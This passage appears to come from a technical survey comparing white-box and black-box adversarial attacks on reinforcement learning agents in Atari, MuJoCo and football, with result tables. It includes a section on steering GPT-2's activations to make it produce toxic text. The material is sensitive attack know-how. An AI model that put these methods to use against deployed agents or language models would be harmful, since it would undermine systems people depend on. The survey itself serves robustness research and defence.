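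### Using the victim's values to choose the moment

Most of the attacks described so far alter every frame. An attacker who can alter only a few has to choose which ones, and the victim's value estimates or action probabilities can help with that choice.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, attacked an A3C agent playing Pong. They computed every perturbation from the victim's own network, with $\epsilon=0.001$, and varied only the timing. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 frames per game, did little damage. Perturbing only the frames where the victim's value estimate exceeded 1.4, about 120 per game, did much more damage because the agent was close to scoring in those frames. Since both attacks altered roughly the same number of frames, the comparison shows that timing increased the damage, but not how many fewer frames an attacker could alter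 for the same damage.

In another experiment in the same paper, Kos and Song computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it in the next nine. This took less computation, though every frame was still altered, and it worked as well as computing a new perturbation for each frame. Consecutive frames look much alike, so the victim's gradient at one frame remains useful for the next few.

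Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did measure the saving at equal damage. Their attacker acts only when the victim has a strong preference among its actions:

$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s)\ge\beta.$$

The half-trained agent in the toy problem, which picks its two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, has $c=0.6$. An agent that gives all its actions the same probability has $c=0$. For DQN victims, Lin and colleagues again turned Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. When $c$ reached the threshold $\beta$, the attacker altered the image to make the victim take the action it had given the lowest probability.

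They tested A3C and DQN victims on five games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command) and looked for the lowest rate of attack that reduced the score as much as attacking every frame did. On average, it was 25% of frames. That figure doesn't show how much the victim's preferences contributed, because attacking every frame may be unnecessary even without using them. For example, attacking a random half of the frames might have done the same damage, and the preferences would then account only for the drop from 50% to 25%.

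Timing attacks by the victim's value estimate can waste them, because a high estimate means that the victim expects a large reward, but not necessarily that its next action matters. In the toy problem, the agent in Prosper collects its reward forever, so its value is high even though attacking it there is useless. The preference rule avoids such attacks if the victim's action probabilities reflect how much its choice matters. For a DQN victim, however, the rule depends on the scale of the rewards. Q-values of 9 and 0 give $c\approx1$, while 0.9 and 0 give only 0.42, so the attacker has to choose $\beta$ separately for each game.

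An eavesdropper can estimate when to attack. Inkawhich and colleagues trained a model to predict the next frame for each possible action, then estimated the value of each predicted frame using a second model trained on the victim's rewards. Their attacker acted when these values differed widely. This did markedly more damage than attacking at random moments with the same imitator's gradients, so the estimated values were useful. It did less damage than an attack timed by the preferences of a substitute player trained in the game. But that attack also used the substitute's gradients, which the researchers consider stronger than the imitator's, so better timing may explain only part of its advantage.

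In Pong, anyone watching the screen can see some of this information, because the victim's move matters most when the ball is near its paddle. None of these three papers compares value-based timing with a simple rule about the ball's position, so they probably overstate how much access to the victim's values helps in that game.

### The ordering in recent tests

The 2017 victims were small networks, and attack methods have improved since. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* repeated the comparison on Breakout with nine attacks and four kinds of victim, testing each attack both with the victim's own network and with a substitute policy. The table gives the victim's average score over ten runs for the fast gradient sign method and the paper's own attack, AAT. AAT trains a network to produce perturbations that account for earlier perturbations and the effect on future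 reward.

| Victim | No attack | Sign method, victim's network | Sign method, substitute | AAT, victim's network | AAT, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 356 | 34 | 118 | 7 | 28 |
| A3C | 385 | 35 | 120 | 8 | 20 |
| TRPO | 416 | 35 | 128 | 6 | 22 |
| PPO | 427 | 41 | 130 | 7 | 20 |

All nine attacks were weaker against all four victims when they used a substitute. The sign method still took away about three-quarters as many points with a substitute as with the victim's own network, and the access gap was 84 to 94 points. With AAT, the gap was only 12 to 22 points. AAT with a substitute did more damage on average than the sign method with the victim's own network, so a developer who had tested only the sign method, with full access, would have underestimated the damage an outsider could do.

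The proposed explanation for the gap is that perturbations fit the substitute too closely. Inkawhich and colleagues saw hints of this in 2019, when refining each perturbation over several steps of the sign method worked no better than taking a single step. Refinement makes a perturbation more effective against the network that supplies the gradients, but some of that gain is lost against another network.

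Newer results from related systems suggest that the gap depends on how similar the two networks are. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested robot policies that learn by copying demonstrations instead of from rewards. Attacks generally transferred best between policies trained with the same algorithm, as in Huang and colleagues' Atari games. *Off the Rails* (2026) computed a single perturbation for each of four driving planners and tried it on the other three. These perturbations had almost no effect on planners with a different architecture and some effect within one family. In *BadWAM* (2026), which attacks robot controllers that predict future images as well as actions, transferred attacks were nearly as effective as direct ones. One controller completed 67.0% of its tasks under a direct attack and 71.3% under an attack computed on a related controller.

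The attack's strength also depends on the choice of substitute. *ARB4WM* (2026) attacked agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a model of their environment, on a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target. Perturbations computed on one member, Dreamer-InfoNCE, lowered the other agents' scores by about 76% of the maximum score, averaged over several perturbation sizes. Perturbations computed on the original Dreamer lowered them by about 55%. An attacker who can train several substitutes may therefore do much better than a test with a single substitute would indicate.

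One recent result seems to reverse the ordering. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *SEBA* that their attack, which can query the victim during training but cannot see its gradients, did more damage on Atari than most white-box attacks. Only the white-box method of Sun and colleagues did better. All the attacks had the same limit on pixel changes, but they used different methods, and SEBA's learns from the victim's rewards over many steps of play. The same attack might therefore still do better if it could read the gradients.

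## Simulated robots: attacks computed from the victim's networks and attacks learned by trial

Simulated robots observe far fewer numbers than agents that play Atari games, so an attacker can learn by trial and error how to alter those numbers. Hopper, a one-legged robot, observes 11 numbers that describe the position and speed of its body and joints. Walker2d, a pair of legs, and HalfCheetah, a running animal seen from the side, each observe 17, and the four-legged Ant observes 111. All four run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The victim chooses how hard to drive each joint and earns reward mostly for moving forward.

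The numbers in each observation are first normalised to a similar scale. The attacker then alters the observation at every step, changing each number by at most $\epsilon$. This budget is 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. As before, $B(s)$ is the set of false observations the budget allows in state $s$.

### The critic attack

The critic attack, which dates from 2018, uses the victim's own estimate of how good its actions are. The attacker looks for the false observation that leads the victim to the action with the lowest estimated value:

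$$\hat s=\arg\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}Q(s,\pi(\hat s)).$$

The attacker computes how the victim's action changes with each number in the observation, and how the Q-value changes with the action. Multiplying the two gives a gradient, which the attacker uses to move the observation a small step in the direction that lowers the Q-value. The attacker then clips the observation to keep the total change within the allowed budget, and repeats. The attack requires the weights of both the policy and the critic. The original formula calculated the Q-value as if the robot were in the false state, and Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that the attack worked better when they used the true state instead.

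The formula does not apply to victims trained with PPO, whose critics estimate the value $V(s)$ of a state rather than the value of each action. For these victims, Zhang and colleagues chose false observations $\hat s$ that lowered $V(\hat s)$. But $V(\hat s)$ is the value of actually being in state $\hat s$, and the robot is still in its true state $s$. Suppose one false observation looks like a stumble, with an estimated value of 4, but the victim responds to it with almost its usual action. Another looks safe, with a value of 9, but the victim's response to it would topple the robot. The attack picks the first and does little harm. Because it doesn't take the victim's policy into account, it can make this mistake even with a perfect critic.

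Real critics are also imperfect, because training fits them to the states the victim visits in normal play, while an attack pushes the robot into states that were rare or absent in training. Zhang and colleagues add that a critic's output may change sharply in response to tiny changes that have no real effect, or the critic may give no useful gradient. The victim doesn't need its critic after training, so a developer could release the agent without it.

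Even an exact Q-function would ignore the attacker's later interference, because $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the victim takes action $a$ and then carries on undisturbed. Suppose the victim can cross a bridge or follow a road. Undisturbed, it earns 10 by the bridge and 5 by the road. Under attack, it falls off the bridge and earns 0, but on the road an attacker can only reduce its earnings to 4. An attacker who steers the victim to the action with the lowest Q-value at every step sends it onto the road, where it earns 4. An attacker who plans ahead lets the victim start across the bridge and then makes it fall, so it earns 0.

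Sun and colleagues use small decision problems of this kind to prove that four common one-step attacks can miss the strongest attack. One of the four makes the best action less likely, another makes the worst action more likely, a third lowers the expected Q-value, and the last changes the victim's choice as much as possible.

### Two one-step attacks that avoid the critic

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper proposed two replacements. The maximal action difference attack ignores value altogether and looks for the observation that changes the victim's action most. A PPO victim draws its action from a bell curve with mean $\pi(s)$ and a spread given by $\Sigma$, and the attacker solves

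$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\big).$$

The formula squares the change in each joint's drive and divides the result by that drive's normal variance. A change of 0.2 counts for 4 if the normal standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.16 if it is 0.5. The formula's value and gradient are both zero at the true observation, so the attacker adds random noise to start the search. The attack needs only the policy's weights.

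The justification is a theorem in the same paper. The most that any attack can take from the victim's value is at most $\alpha$ times the largest change it can cause in the victim's action probabilities, where

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|.$$

A victim whose actions barely change is therefore safe, but a robot can also act very differently and still run well. The bound is also loose, since with $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 182, although the total return is at most 10.

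The Robust Sarsa attack goes back to lowering a Q-value, but the attacker trains a new Q-function by watching the victim play. Sarsa is an older learning method named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. The attacker minimises

$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big(Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big)^2.$$

The first sum makes each estimate agree with the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The second penalises a Q-function that changes a lot when the action changes a little, since such jumps are usually artifacts of the network and would send the attack in a useless direction. The attacker then uses the new Q-function in the critic attack's formula. This requires the policy's weights and a record of its states, actions and rewards, but not its critic. The Q-function still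 describes undisturbed play, so Robust Sarsa can make the same mistake at the fork.

### Learning the attack by trial

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, with the victim as part of its environment. At each step the attacker's network receives the true state $s$ and outputs a change $\Delta$. The attacker clips $s+\Delta$ to the budget and passes the result to the victim, which acts on it. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's reward $r$. PPO adjusts the attacker's network to increase its total reward over the whole episode, so the attacker can learn to wait for the bridge.

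This learned adversary doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients, but it does need a frozen copy of the victim to train against, control over what that copy observes, and access to the true state and the reward. The 2021 paper calls the victim a black box, but this is a lot of access for an outsider to have.

The same paper includes an example without gradients, in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal and stores its values in a table instead of a network. An attacker that can report a neighbouring square in place of the true one can make the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. The agent is vulnerable because its plan relies on knowing exactly where it is. Gradients can help an attacker find errors in a network, but finding a flaw like this one requires following the consequences over several steps.

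The two-part attack by Sun and colleagues described earlier, called PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), combines learning by trial with gradients. On these robots the learned part, the director, proposes the action $\hat a$ that it would like the victim to take. The other part, the actor, uses the victim's gradients to find the observation that brings the victim closest to it:

$$\tilde s=\arg\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\lVert\pi(\tilde s)-\hat a\rVert.$$

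For Ant, PA-AD's director chooses 8 numbers, one per motor, while the learned adversary has to choose 111. PA-AD needs the same practice as the learned adversary, plus the policy's weights.

### Returns on the same victims

Sun and colleagues attacked the same PPO victims as the 2021 paper, with the same budgets, and reprinted many of its results, so the results from both papers can go in one table. Each figure is the victim's average return over 50 episodes. The last row comes from Sun and colleagues, and the others come from the 2021 paper.

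| Attack | What it uses from the victim | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | Nothing | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Critic | Critic's weights | 1,464 | 3,424 | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| Action difference, from an imitator | Recorded states and actions | 2,234 | 2,786 | 1,637 | 3,668 |
| Action difference | Policy's weights | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
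| Robust Sarsa | Policy's weights, recorded play with rewards | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| Learned adversary | Practice against the victim | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | Practice and policy's weights | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

A negative return usually means that the robot ran backwards. Robust Sarsa nearly stopped HalfCheetah and Ant, while the learned adversary turned them round.

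On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the critic attack did less damage than random noise, but the results varied so much between episodes that both differences could be due to chance. The 2021 paper also attacked victims trained in six other ways, some hardened against attack and some with memory, for a total of 28 victims across the four tasks. Random noise, which requires no access to the critic, did more damage than the critic attack on 14 of the 28. Four of those 14 had been trained against the critic attack. Excluding those four, noise did more damage on 10 of 24.

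Robust Sarsa, using a Q-function estimated from the victim's play, did more damage than the critic attack in every column. The difference ranged from 670 points on Hopper to 5,272 on HalfCheetah. A developer who tested these victims only with the critic attack would have thought them much safer than they were. The results don't show that an outsider's estimate is better than a developer's critic in general, because PPO's critic estimates a different quantity and Robust Sarsa also follows the policy's gradients.

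### The victim's weights or a copy made from recordings

The two action difference attacks have the same objective and differ only in the network that supplies the gradients. For one, Zhang and colleagues recorded the victim's states and actions for 100 episodes, trained an imitator with the same layout as the victim, and computed the altered observations from the imitator. This was their version of the eavesdropping attack that Inkawhich and colleagues had tried on Atari.

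The attack that read the victim's own weights did more damage than the imitator's attack on Ant, by 1,909 points, and on Hopper, by 824. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah the imitator's attack did slightly more damage, by margins small enough to be chance. The Hopper figure is doubtful because one of the results behind it, 2,234 ± 1,103 (mean and standard deviation), also appears in the paper as the result of the imitator's attack on a different Hopper victim, one with memory. One of the two entries may be a copying error.

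The action difference attack left the victim with a lower return when it used the imitator for 19 of the 28 victims, and when it used the real weights for the other 9. Many of the margins are tiny, so this is not evidence that imitators are better, but the real weights clearly gave no consistent advantage. A likely reason is that better gradients help an attacker find the largest possible change in the victim's action, which is often not the most harmful change. Hiding the weights offered most of these victims little protection against this attack if the attacker could record enough play.

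The attack's damage also varies between victims, even when they learned the same task by the same method. In the 2020 paper, the action difference attack reduced a Walker2d victim's return only from 4,620 to 4,469, about as much as random noise did. The 2021 victim lost about 1,600 points at the same budget. A gap measured on one victim could therefore be quite different on another.

### Gradients and planning

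Robust Sarsa uses the policy's gradients but doesn't plan for its own later interference. The learned adversary plans without gradients, and PA-AD does both. Comparing PA-AD with each of the others gives a rough measure of what planning and gradients contribute:

| Extra return lost by the victim | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From adding planning (PA-AD against Robust Sarsa) | 634 | 532 | 845 | 2,848 |
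| From adding gradients (PA-AD against the learned adversary) | 476 | 282 | −304 | 1,708 |

Planning added more to the attack's damage than gradients did in all four tasks. The learned adversary also did more damage than Robust Sarsa to 23 of the 2021 paper's 28 victims, without using any of the victim's internals.

These differences are only approximate. The researchers reported the best of 30 Robust Sarsa value functions, the best of 50 PA-AD attackers, and the best of roughly 100 to 200 learned adversaries, so the search was least thorough for Robust Sarsa. Both planning attacks also needed access to the victim, because they learned by practising on it. An eavesdropper who could never alter the victim's observations could still build an imitation of the victim, but would have to practise on the imitation instead.

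The second row comes closer to isolating the effect of access, because a PA-AD attacker has everything the learned adversary has, plus the victim's weights. The negative figure for HalfCheetah therefore means that PA-AD's search missed a stronger attack that was available to it. One possible cause is PA-AD's actor, which takes a single step of the sign method in the implementation Sun and colleagues describe. That step moves every number in the observation by the full $\epsilon$, while the learned adversary can change some numbers less than others.

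Access to the victim's weights helped most on Ant, which has by far the most numbers to alter, so an attacker without gradients faces the hardest search there. Sun and colleagues also report that PA-AD trained faster than the learned adversary and was less sensitive to its settings.

### What happens with images

Sun and colleagues tested the same attacks on Atari games, where observations are far larger, using seven DQN victims and six trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. They trained the learned adversary and PA-AD for the same number of frames, 5 million against the DQN victims and 10 million against the A2C victims. The table shows three of the DQN victims.

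| Attack | Boxing | Pong | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 21 | 46,278 |
| Random noise | 95 | 21 | 44,725 |
| Learned adversary | 94 | 20 | 43,615 |
| Sign method, one step at a time | 53 | −10 | 17,012 |
| PA-AD | 19 | −21 | 0 |

The learned adversary did little more damage than random noise to any of the 13 victims. The plain sign method, which uses the victim's gradients but doesn't plan, beat it on all 13. On the robots, by contrast, attacks that planned without using gradients had been stronger than gradient attacks that didn't plan. The learned adversary has to choose whole images, whereas PA-AD's director only chooses how to change the victim's action.

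The attack that used the victim's weights was far stronger than the one that didn't on Atari, but weaker on HalfCheetah. Even on image-based agents, an attacker can succeed without gradients. SEBA, described in the previous section, learned strong attacks on Atari from queries alone, so a better search can make up for much of the missing access.

### Victims hardened against attack

The weights also mattered more for some victims trained to resist attack. The 2020 paper's method, SA-PPO, adds a penalty during training whenever a small change in the observation would change the victim's action a lot. PA-AD cut the SA-PPO Ant's return to −1,296, while the learned adversary left it at 2,511, high enough to make the defence look successful. On Walker2d, PA-AD left a return of 1,042 and the learned adversary left 2,908. The gap between the two attacks was more than twice as large as for the ordinary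 victim on Ant, and more than six times as large on Walker2d. On Hopper it was smaller, 220 points instead of 476.

A smooth victim may be harder to attack by trial because most altered observations hardly affect it, which gives the attacker little to learn from. Neither paper tests this explanation. A developer who relied on the learned adversary would have badly overestimated how well the SA-PPO Ant could withstand attack.

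The 2021 paper hardened victims by training them in turns with a learned adversary. Against the best Ant victim of this kind, the learned adversary reduced the return to 3,765 and PA-AD reduced it to 220. This gap is less informative, because the victim had been trained against the learned adversary but not against PA-AD. When Sun and colleagues instead trained Hopper victims in turns with PA-AD, the learned adversary was the stronger attack, reducing the return to 1,529 compared with 2,521 for PA-AD. A victim's training can therefore determine which attack looks stronger, even when the attackers' access stays the same.

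### Two newer attacks that plan

In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose an attack called STAR, which assumes full access to the victim's network. They criticise earlier white-box attacks for following the gradient at each step and spreading the perturbation over the whole observation. STAR learns a soft mask, a set of weights that concentrates the perturbation on the parts of the observation that matter. Its objective also rewards perturbations that are closely tied to the state and to the victim's action, which is meant to drive the victim through a wider range of states, including ones where it is vulnerable.

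The motivating example is a four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The robot strayed a little but still reached the goal when the attack spread its perturbation evenly over the sensors. When the attack concentrated the same budget on the sensor readings of what lay ahead, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit used on the MuJoCo victims, each number has its own cap, so leaving one unchanged doesn't let the attacker change the others more. An $\ell_2$ limit, which Zhang, Duan and colleagues note is often preferred for physical measurements, caps the combined change, so an attacker can change some numbers more by leaving others alone. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 1, for example, an attacker can change each of 16 numbers by 0.25 or a single number by 1.

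STAR is designed to improve on other white-box attacks. Any improvement would come from using the same access better, so it would not measure how much that access adds.

The attack in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (AAT), whose Breakout results appear in the previous section, avoids one weakness of the victim's critic and Robust Sarsa's Q-function, which both describe undisturbed play. The attacker disturbs the victim with random or gradient-based perturbations and records the states, perturbations, actions and rewards. It then fits its own value functions to this record, so they describe play under attack. It uses them to estimate each perturbation's advantage, which is how much better the perturbation works than the average one in the same state.

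A transformer, a type of network that can use earlier items in a sequence, learns from the record to produce new perturbations, drawing on several spans of past time at once. A strongest attack on a fixed victim without memory needs only the current state, so this history probably helps, if at all, by making a good attack easier to learn or by supplying information missing from the current observation.

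AAT's white-box attacker knows the victim's weights, its training method and the environment, while the black-box attacker works from a substitute for the victim. The paper reports that AAT beats the existing attacks that learn from reward by about 3%, in tests that include Atari, simulated control tasks and football. That margin compares AAT with other methods, whereas the effect of access is the difference between AAT's two versions. This difference combines two kinds of access, because the white-box attacker both reads the victim's weights and records how the victim reacts to being disturbed. A third version, with recordings of the disturbed victim but gradients from a substitute, would show how much of the difference comes from the weights.

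## Two-player games: seeing the victim's internal state or estimating it

In the Atari and robot experiments, the attacker altered what the victim observed. In a two-player game, the attacker is the victim's opponent and can influence the victim's observations only through its own moves. The victim's gradients are then much less useful, because they show how the victim's action depends on its input but not which of the attacker's moves would lead to that input several steps later. An attacker with access to the victim can still read its internal state at each step and use it as extra information about the game, while an attacker without access can try to estimate the same information from play.

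Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies that neither saw the victim's internal state nor estimated it. The attacker played against a frozen victim and received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Results varied widely between victims. In a sumo game, where the attacker lost immediately if it fell over, it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the attackers won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than normal opponents did.

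To find out why the attacks worked, Gleave and colleagues recorded the victims' activations and compared them with a statistical model of activations during normal play. The adversary produced the least typical activations of any opponent, slightly less typical than those produced by an opponent that moved at random. The adversary never saw these activations, but one that did might detect a move's unusual effect on the victim long before the game ended.

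### Four attackers in simulated football

Casper and colleagues gave attackers this kind of information in Google Research Football. Two agents each control a team of 11, moving one player at a time while simple rules move the others. Each agent receives the last four frames as grids of 72 by 96 pixels, which mark the two teams, the ball and the active player. It chooses among 19 actions, such as a short pass, a shot or a sprint. The reward is 1 for scoring a goal, -1 for conceding one, and 0.1 for moving the ball a tenth of the way up the pitch.

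The researchers trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each. In the first half of training, the victims played a rule-based bot and received a bonus for varied play. In the second half, they played another trained agent and received a penalty for variation, which encouraged more deterministic play. Such a victim's action probabilities often nearly reveal its next move.

Casper and colleagues then froze the victims and trained four kinds of attacker for 50 million steps. All four saw the state of the game and learned with PPO. They differed only in what they saw of the victim:

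| Attacker | What it sees of the victim | p value against the control |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box control | Nothing internal | – |
| Action and value | The probability of each of the 19 actions, and the value estimate | 0.00638 |
| Latent | The activations of the network's final layer | 0.00001 |
| Full | All of these signals | 0.00002 |

The researchers supplied each signal for a different reason. The action probabilities help the attacker anticipate what the victim will do next. *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, 2021), an undergraduate thesis that preceded the football paper, gives the example of a kicker who knows which way the goalkeeper is about to move.

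The victim's value estimate should help the attacker train its own critic. When one side gains what the other loses, $V_\alpha(s)\approx -V_v(s)$, so the critic could start by reversing the sign of the victim's estimate. To make this easy, Casper and colleagues fed the signals into the attacker's network at both its first fully connected layer, which allows complicated uses of a signal, and its last, which allows simple ones.

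The approximation is fairly rough in this game, because moving the ball up the pitch rewards one side without penalizing the other. The victim's critic also learned its estimates against its training opponents, so they can be wrong for this attacker. For example, the critic may give a high value to holding the ball near the victim's own goal because the bot rarely took it away there, even though the attacker has learned to do so. In the thesis, Casper argues that such errors matter little as long as the estimates aren't too noisy, because the attacker's network can learn to correct a consistent bias.

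The victim's activations were the most useful signal. They were meant to give the attacker rich, general information about how the victim represents the state. All three white-box attackers beat the control, and the two that saw the activations did best. Both scored as well after 5 million steps as the control did after 50 million. At 3,000 steps per game, that is about 1,700 games instead of 17,000.

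The p values come from one-sided t tests across the 20 victims. Each is the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the extra signals made no difference. All three stay below 0.02 even when tripled, which is the strictest usual correction for making three comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain the results, at least for these victims and this game.

The victim's network computes both its action probabilities and its value estimate from the final layer's activations. The latent attacker could therefore derive both, so in principle the full attacker received no extra information. This fits the two attackers' nearly identical results. It also means that the activations helped with more than predicting the victim's next move and expected score.

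### A higher ceiling or faster learning

The white-box attackers were still ahead after 50 million steps. Casper and colleagues call this higher "asymptotic performance", meaning a higher level once learning has flattened out, but the lead can also mean that the control was still learning or had got stuck. As explained earlier, if the attackers see the whole state, the signals can't improve the best performance achievable against these fixed victims.

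The attackers may have seen almost all of the state, but not all of it. For example, if each agent's grids mark only its own active player, the victim's activations could reveal which of its 11 players the victim was controlling. The ceiling would then be higher for an attacker that read those activations.

Faster learning seems the more likely explanation for most of the lead. The victim's network has already trained for 50 million steps on these grids, so an attacker that receives its activations doesn't have to learn to process the grids from scratch. Some of the attacker's advantage may therefore come from features that describe the football pitch and have little to do with this particular victim.

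A different control could separate the two: giving an attacker the activations of another trained football agent, run on the same frames. If it learned as quickly as the latent attacker, the benefit would come from knowledge of the task. None of the four attackers provides this control. In the thesis, Casper found that attackers trained against one victim did about as well against another, which suggests that they had mostly learned to play good football. But those victims were weak, and the attackers received no internal signals.

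Two more experiments would help settle whether white-box access raises the best score an attacker can reach. The simpler one is to keep training the control until its score stops rising, though it could still be stuck at a poor strategy. The other is to train a second network, which sees only the game, to copy the moves of a finished white-box attacker. If the copy won by as much as the original, the control must have lacked training rather than information.

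The difference matters when a developer decides how to release an agent. If the internal signals only reduce the number of games an attacker needs to practice, hiding them protects the victim only as long as the developer can also limit how many games an outsider plays. Hiding them protects the victim even from an outsider with unlimited practice if the signals make a stronger attack possible than practice alone could produce.

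### Altering GPT-2's activations

Casper and colleagues ran a second comparison on GPT-2-small, a language model with 117 million parameters. The attacker tried to make the model write toxic text. In each trial, GPT-2 first produced a string of 10 tokens (words or pieces of words). The attacker then chose 768 numbers, which changed the model's activations for those tokens in its fourth layer. GPT-2 continued the text for another 15 tokens, and the attacker's reward was the toxicity score that a separate classifier gave them.

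Both kinds of attacker received a summary of the first 10 tokens, which another language model had encoded as 768 numbers. The white-box attacker also saw GPT-2's fourth-layer activations for the last of those tokens. Both could alter the activations, so the black-box control had far more access than its name suggests. The experiment therefore measures how much reading activations helps an attacker that can already change them.

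Casper and colleagues trained nine attackers of each kind for 150,000 steps. The white-box attackers learned faster and were ahead at 90,000 steps (p = 0.00193), but by 150,000 steps the two groups performed about equally. The researchers call the improvement "modest". They give no reason for testing at 90,000 steps. If they picked that point after looking at the curves, the p value overstates the evidence.

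We would expect this if reading the activations only speeds up learning. GPT-2's activations depend only on the tokens, and the summary probably kept most of what the attacker needed to know about them. The football attackers had a much harder problem because they had to interpret images and plan over long games, which may be why their advantage lasted longer.

### Training a victim against white-box attackers

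Developers may also want to use attacks to make an agent more robust. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, an agent trains alongside attackers that disturb it. Casper and colleagues tested whether white-box attackers work better for this training, using HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Each victim had three attackers, and in each episode one of them, chosen at random, made limited changes to the victim's actions. The white-box attackers saw the victim's intended action and the activations of its penultimate layer.

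The researchers trained 50 victims of each kind for 2.5 million steps and kept the best 25. They then removed the attackers and tested each victim under 64 combinations of friction and body mass. Victims trained against white-box attackers did better than victims trained without any attacker (p = 0.036), but not clearly better than those trained against black-box attackers.

The signals may have added little information here. HalfCheetah's state is only 17 numbers, so an attacker can interpret it easily without them. The victim was learning at the same time, so the meaning of its activations kept changing. The test also measured how well victims coped with altered physics, such as a slippery floor. Victims could have become harder to attack without doing better on that test, so the experiment doesn't rule out that benefit.

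### Estimating the victim's value

An attacker who can't read the victim's value estimate can build a substitute for it. In *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies* (2022), Gong, Yang and colleagues trained a surrogate network during the attack to estimate the victim's value from the victim's rewards, much as Robust Sarsa learned a Q-function for the simulated robots. They assumed that the attacker knows these rewards, since the rules of an environment are usually public.

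The attacker uses the surrogate to decide what to explore. Gong and colleagues adapted a standard technique that rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. One network, $g$, has fixed random weights, and another, $\hat g$, learns to predict its output. The prediction is poor for inputs unlike those in training, so its error serves as a bonus for novelty:

$$e(s)=\lVert \hat g(\phi(s))-g(\phi(s))\rVert^2.$$

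Usually, $\phi(s)$ is the raw observation, but Gong and colleagues used the activations of the surrogate's penultimate layer. A robot can put its limbs in many new positions, most of which make no difference to the victim. The surrogate's activations should change mainly when something affects the victim's expected score, so the bonus directs the attacker toward new states that affect that score.

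They tested the attack on five games between simulated robots and one version of StarCraft II, a strategy game. The comparison attack was an earlier method by Guo and colleagues, which trains the attacker to raise its own reward and lower the victim's. The table gives the attackers' win rates in percent:

| Game | Guo's method | With a novelty bonus from raw observations | With a novelty bonus from the surrogate |
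|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 76 | 79 | 84 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 66 | 71 | 76 |
| Sumo Ants | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Sumo Humans | 43 | 44 | 46 |
| Run to Goal Ants | 3 | 10 | 27 |
| StarCraft II | 96 | 96 | 96 |

Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the surrogate's activations. The average gain over the six games is 4.8 points. Gong and colleagues report 5.8, which matches the average over only the five robot games. More than half of the total gain comes from Run to Goal Ants, where the win rate rose from 10% to 27%. The other gains are between 0 and 5 points, and a win rate near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points over the 100 games they used for each evaluation.

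Gong and colleagues call the version with raw observations "victim-unaware", but it also trains a surrogate of the victim's value, because its objective includes lowering that value. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of using the surrogate to guide exploration, but it doesn't test an attacker that has no surrogate.

It is also unclear how much the surrogate reveals about the victim. The robot games are zero-sum, so the victim's value is roughly the attacker's own value with the sign reversed, and the attacker already has a critic that estimates its own value. The attacker could have used activations from that critic instead. If those worked as well, the improvement would come from better exploration rather than from new information about the victim.

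One of the defence tests also supports this. When Gong and colleagues hid the attacker's position from the victim in You Shall Not Pass, the victim avoided losing to Guo's attacker in 99% of games, up from 28%. Against their own attacker, the figure rose only from 18% to 40%. Their attacker still won 60% of games against a victim that couldn't see it, so it must be doing more than confusing the victim's observations, perhaps by getting in the way.

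None of these comparisons includes an attacker with access to the victim's real critic. Such an attacker might even do worse than one with a surrogate, because the victim's critic learned from games against its training opponents, while the surrogate learns from games against the current attacker.

### Predicting the victim's next move

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, estimated the victim's policy instead. Their attacker, APIL, trains together with an imitator that predicts the victim's next action at each step. The attacker receives this prediction along with the state, so its policy has the form $\pi_\alpha(a\mid s,\tilde a)$, where $\tilde a$ is the predicted action.

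The imitator learns through generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the imitator's actions from the victim's, and the imitator earns reward when the discriminator mistakes its actions for the victim's. The examples of the victim's play, which are normally fixed in GAIL, keep changing here because a better attacker pushes the victim into new situations, so the imitator has to keep learning.

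Bui and colleagues prove that this need not be fatal. Suppose the imitator trained against an attacker with policy $\pi_\alpha$, and the attacker ends up with policy $\pi_\alpha^*$. The imitator's score on its training objective then differs from the best attainable against $\pi_\alpha^*$ by at most

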